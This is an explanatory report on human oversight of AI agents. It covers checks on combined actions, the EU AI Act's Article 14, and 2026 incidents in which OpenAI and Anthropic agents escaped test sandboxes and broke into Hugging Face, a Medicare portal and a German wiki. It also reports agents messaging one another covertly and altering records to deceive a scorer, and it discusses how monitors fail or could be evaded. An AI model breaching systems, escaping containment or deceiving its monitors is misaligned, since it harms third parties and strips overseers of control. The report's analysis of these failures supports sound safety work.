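A limit on single actions can fail when the harm comes from a combination of actions. Huang argues that users authorise a task and programs check individual operations, but nobody checks the outcome, where the harm appears. A log could list 47 approvals without showing what the approved actions would add up to.

The three incidents above are not the best examples of this. At PocketOS one command did all the damage, and a rule against that command would have prevented it. The same is probably true of Replit. Yue's agent did cause harm through many small steps, but the steps were all of the same kind, so a daily total would have caught them.

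A limit on the total helps whenever small amounts add up. Suppose a customer service agent may refund up to $50 without approval, and it wrongly refunds $40 to each of 200 people. Every refund is within the $50 limit, but the company loses $8,000. A daily cap of $1,000 on total refunds would stop the agent after 25 refunds.

Other sequences combine different actions. An agent that is short of storage might delete old backups, which seems safe because the live database is intact. Later it might rebuild the live database from scratch, which seems safe because a company normally has backups. Each step would be recoverable if the other had not happened. A table of permitted actions cannot prevent this, because whether people can undo a deletion depends on which copies are left. The company could instead set a rule about the result, for example that at least one recent copy must always exist where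 the agent cannot reach it.

Leaks are even harder to guard against, because office agents routinely read confidential reports and publish files on websites. Anthropic describes a case at its own offices in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to put it on a public site for sharing code. Undoing an upload doesn't help once strangers have copied the file. To block the upload, a check has to take into account what the file contains and who will be able to see it.

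An automated check stopped that upload. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model examines each tool call before it runs and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the program goes back to asking the user. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's subscriptions since August 2026. The second model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had also been shown, and its performance did not decline during long sessions.

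A model can check at the speed of the agent, which a person cannot. But the 89 per cent may not apply to the agent's own mistakes, because researchers had written the dangerous commands and inserted them. Ghanem argues that models with similar training tend to make similar errors, so a checking model may overlook exactly what the acting model gets wrong. He proposes to measure this with a ratio:

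*share of the agent's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses.*

A ratio of 1 means the checker finds the agent's errors as often as it finds anyone else's. The checker missed 11 per cent of planted commands in Anthropic's experiment, so if the ratio were 3, it would miss 33 per cent of the agent's own dangerous commands. Ghanem has not measured the ratio for auto mode, and says his wider claim about models that build, defend and test software is still a hypothesis.

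Data from real use are mildly encouraging. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to live systems. A checker that is right nine times in ten is much better than a tired reviewer, but a company still needs backups and caps for the cases it gets wrong.

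### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI. It applies to high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

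The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article explicitly requires them to remain aware of automation bias.

Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Yue's attempts to stop OpenClaw from her phone would not have met this requirement, because they did not interrupt the agent. A button that halted an agent halfway through moving customer records would also fail to meet it if the records were left in disorder.

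Article 14 does not require that an overseer be able to respond before harm becomes irreversible, and it sets no minimum time for a review or maximum number of reviews per hour. A provider could therefore give an agent a well-designed stop button and still connect it to a database that the agent can erase in nine seconds. By contrast, the thirty-minute rule for reactors and the ten seconds' notice for self-driving cars both force designers to compare what a person can do with how fast a fault develops.

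A regulator could argue that such a system is not open to effective oversight, whatever buttons it has. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer support for that reading. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and hold that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something is wrong and have enough control to act on it. Yue could see the problem but lacked the control to act on it. Someone who approves a command every 36 seconds can refuse one, but often doesn't understand enough to know when to. Gaube and colleagues also list time among the conditions an organisation has to provide.

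Huang similarly complains that Article 14 never specifies whether people must oversee single operations or their combined outcome. The law is deliberately general because it covers uses from exam marking to power grids, and no single number of seconds could suit them all. Technical standards for particular uses could set the numbers, much as nuclear regulators did.

The article would not have covered the three incidents in any case. Email assistants and programming agents are not high-risk systems merely because they can delete things. An agent that screened job applicants probably would be high-risk, but its provider still has time to prepare, because the EU postponed the requirements shortly before they were due to apply in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for the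 high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

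## AI agents whose actions were discovered days or months later

Summer Yue and Jer Crane learned within minutes what their AI agents had done. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that agents they were training or testing had entered other organisations' computers days, weeks or months earlier. These agents were often slow enough for a person to stop, but the people who could have stopped them did not know what was happening.

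### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into some of its servers over a weekend and obtained internal data and login details. The company did not yet know whose agents they were.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been measuring how well its models could exploit security weaknesses. In a statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents escaped a test environment that should have kept them off the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

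The technical report that OpenAI published in August has the most detailed timeline. It shows that staff had several chances to prevent the break-in.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents were leaving one another messages and using the internet without permission | Did not recognise how serious it was |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | Traced it to the test and let the test continue |
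| 5 July | Agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool raised another alert | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

On 5 July the staff disconnected the affected service, as Knight Capital's staff should have done with their router. But they resumed testing two days later, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the agents were communicating. Within about a day, agents had reached the internet again. Stopping a system before diagnosing the problem works only if the system stays off until the diagnosis is finished.

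The break-in was slow compared with the failures in financial markets. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, while Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. Almost two days passed between the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers and the download of its source code.

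While OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 19 July, agents gained further access to the company's own systems. On 20 July the two companies shared information about stolen login details and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family, which it had missed.

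Hugging Face had detected and announced the attack before OpenAI's security team discovered the activity through an alert on 19 July. In its July statement, OpenAI said that its own security team had discovered the activity. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until a week after it happened.

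### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and read non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed this in September and said the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

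The Medicare breach did little harm, but the Australian government learned of it only after a long delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and text messages that the government later released. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs that the company began after the Hugging Face break-in. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there did not see the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the incident nine days after the email arrived.

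For up to 55 of the 84 days between the access and the email, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the agency. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first period.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to learn more of the facts before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thought it better to give notice even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without the email. Notice still mattered after the agent had finished, because the agency could not fix a weakness it did not know about, and somebody else might have found it.

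Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in real time during tests, and that this had let it notify the New South Wales government of another hack within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*).

### When people found out

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest of the first three happened in April, according to the Anadolu news agency.

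OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki earlier in the year and used it to exchange messages. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September, after Reuters had revealed it (The Daily Ittefaq, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Fortune* that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI also sent an incident report to EU regulators (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website*, 2026).

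The most recent incident with a public date happened on 20 September, when an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run.

| Incident | Act | Detected | Traced to the company's agents | Stopped | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face: by 16 July; by OpenAI: 19 July | 20 July | Tests: from 19 July; main model: 25 July | 20 July |
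| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | By 12 August | Unknown | 10 September |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | First three: late July | First three: late July | Unknown | Unknown; public in July and September |
| German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public on 5 September |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | Unknown | Unknown | By 25 September | Unknown |
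| New South Wales | Around the end of September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours |

Most of these dates come from the companies whose agents were responsible. The list is likely to grow. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving the company's agents, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) says OpenAI's review goes back to November 2025.

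### Enough time but too little information

During the Flash Crash, traders could see that prices were falling but had only minutes to work out why. In July, OpenAI's staff had days to act but didn't know what their agents were doing. The agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, and the first confirmed leak from Hugging Face's servers came about 76 hours later. If staff had noticed when the agents got online, they could have stopped the tests almost three days before the leak, even if they had taken five and a half hours to react, as they did on 19 July.

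OpenAI did have some of the information. An internal team had noticed the messages in May, and responders examined the agents' activity in June, but nobody with the authority to end the tests put these facts together. The crew at Three Mile Island also had readings that contradicted their diagnosis. More monitoring would have helped OpenAI only if its staff had drawn the right conclusion from it.

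The volume of activity makes oversight harder. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 that had joined the attack. If the agents sent those messages over the seven days studied, they averaged about seven a minute. One person could not have read them all, but would only have needed to notice that the messages existed and ask why.

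People cannot search old records by hand either. One person working full-time would need almost 12 years to read Anthropic's 141,000 transcripts at ten minutes each. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had also reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. Reading 200 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 1,700 people a year. OpenAI uses its own models for its review, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day.

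### Monitors that call a person

The companies' main response is to have software monitor the agents as they work. In OpenAI's system, an AI model examines an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which the agent works through a problem before it acts. The model checks for signs of cheating, data theft or attempts to bypass security controls. When it finds any, the system is supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes.

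At OpenAI, the most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. The company expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

The argument for such monitors is that they can keep up with the agents and do not become less attentive over time. In July, a warning within 30 minutes and a decision 30 minutes later would have taken about one of the 76 hours available. OpenAI says its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. In preliminary experiments, a related tool that reviews actions before they are carried out would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested.

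These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what had gone wrong. A monitor designed by people who have studied one break-in should recognise that break-in but may still miss a different one. The 48-hour notice to New South Wales is better evidence because it came from a new incident, though it is only one case and Kwon cited it while defending his company.

The 30-minute rule may matter as much as the monitor. On 27 June the responders saw unusual activity, worked out which test it came from and found no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the test unless they could show that the alarm was false, and the alarm was real. The rule makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. Pausing by default is easier for a laboratory than for a reactor, because pausing a test usually wastes only time and computing power.

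An hour is still far too long for some actions. A monitor could have saved PocketOS's database only by blocking the command, as Claude Code's auto mode is meant to do. Calling a person makes sense when the harm takes hours to develop.

Hugging Face's experience also supports using AI for defence. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort through security data, flagged the attack. Staff then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. Because the break-in happened over a weekend, Hugging Face has changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

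### False alarms, shared faults and added complexity

A monitor can raise too many alarms to be useful. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day, ten of which are dangerous. Its monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags one harmless task in every thousand. Staff receive about 1,009 alarms a day, of which about 1,000 are false. Checking them all takes more than 500 hours if each takes 30 minutes. People who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false may well start to dismiss them, including the nine that are real.

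OpenAI reserves urgent pages for the most serious alerts. If the monitor pages staff about only one harmless task in 100,000, the false alarms fall to ten a day, which a small team can handle. But a stricter threshold usually misses more dangerous tasks. A laboratory can use a fairly sensitive threshold because a needless pause does it little harm. A company whose agents serve customers would have more reason to raise the threshold, as Citigroup did with its limit on price movements.

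The monitor may also share the faults of the agent it watches, as Ghanem warned about checking models in general. More seriously, agents may learn to hide their actions. OpenAI found that its agents had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to deceive an automatic scorer.

OpenAI replied that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs its monitors read, and that it saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. This is reassuring about the attempts OpenAI found, but a successful attempt would be the hardest to find. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that an independent scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly warned in September that safeguards might fail once AI systems can understand them and plan around them.

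OpenAI therefore wants several independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. The July incident gives some support to this approach, because the alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a security tool that tracked network and account activity and did not depend on what the agents wrote about their plans.

Adding controls also adds parts that can fail, as Maas warned. The login details that OpenAI's agents obtained on 19 July included some for the company's security monitoring tool. At Hugging Face, one safeguard obstructed another when staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack. The providers' safety filters could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one, so they blocked the requests. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run on its own computers.

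Hugging Face advises other organisations to test such a model before they need it. OpenAI plans to use its own models to check regularly that its security controls still work. Such checks can find a broken control, but they are less likely to show how working controls will interact during an attack nobody has imagined.

Monitors cannot remove the delay that people add after an alarm. OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident for four weeks before it sent an email. Kwon says the company will now notify those affected at once, and he told the inquiry that the company would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents. The Australian government is considering one. With a fixed deadline, staff would not have to decide during an investigation whether they know enough to tell anyone.

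### When development outpaces checking

Outside checks of AI development can also come too late. METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis of the July incident on 26 August. They had been working on it since at least 29 July, so it took them at least four weeks to study seven days of agent activity. If a laboratory can train and start using a new model faster than outsiders can examine the last one, the outsiders' findings will arrive after the decisions they should inform.

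In July 2026, employees of leading AI laboratories called for slower development in an open letter. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to War on the Rocks, both argued that AI should advance slowly enough for safety research, evaluation and regulation to keep up. Amodei committed Anthropic to permanently giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but said the details still needed work.

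Amodei acknowledged that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. Donald Trump gave this competition more weight. The Associated Press reported that he vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, a few days after saying the United States would not put on the brakes.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a common slowdown. He pointed to Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Meta's delay shows that a company can wait when it sees a danger, but OpenAI did not see the danger in July until after the break-in. Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company can slow only its own work, and may lose its position if rivals carry on.

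Other critics think the laboratories are offering too little. The commentary in War on the Rocks calls their promises "performative restraint", because the companies would still decide what counts as dangerous and what speed is acceptable. It cites a March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which never came. The outside review of the July incident had a similar weakness, because OpenAI chose the period studied and supplied the data. The commentary acknowledges that voluntary disclosure was still valuable, since the public would otherwise know much less about the incident.

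Slower development may also be unnecessary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a growing gap between what AI can do and what people can control does not by itself show that control is inadequate, because existing safeguards may have a safety margin. It also notes that there is no agreed measure of either AI capability or human control. The 2026 incidents show that the margin was too small in some laboratories' test environments, but they are weaker evidence about products with all their safeguards switched on.

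By 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, and resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the training run of 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government sites. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

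Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a smaller step that a laboratory could take without its rivals' agreement. Each laboratory would publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building takes two months and checking takes three, a laboratory that builds without a break falls another month behind on checking with each system, and is half a year behind after six. Outsiders could then see the backlog growing. But a laboratory could also improve its figures by checking less thoroughly, so it would need to publish what the checkers examined too.
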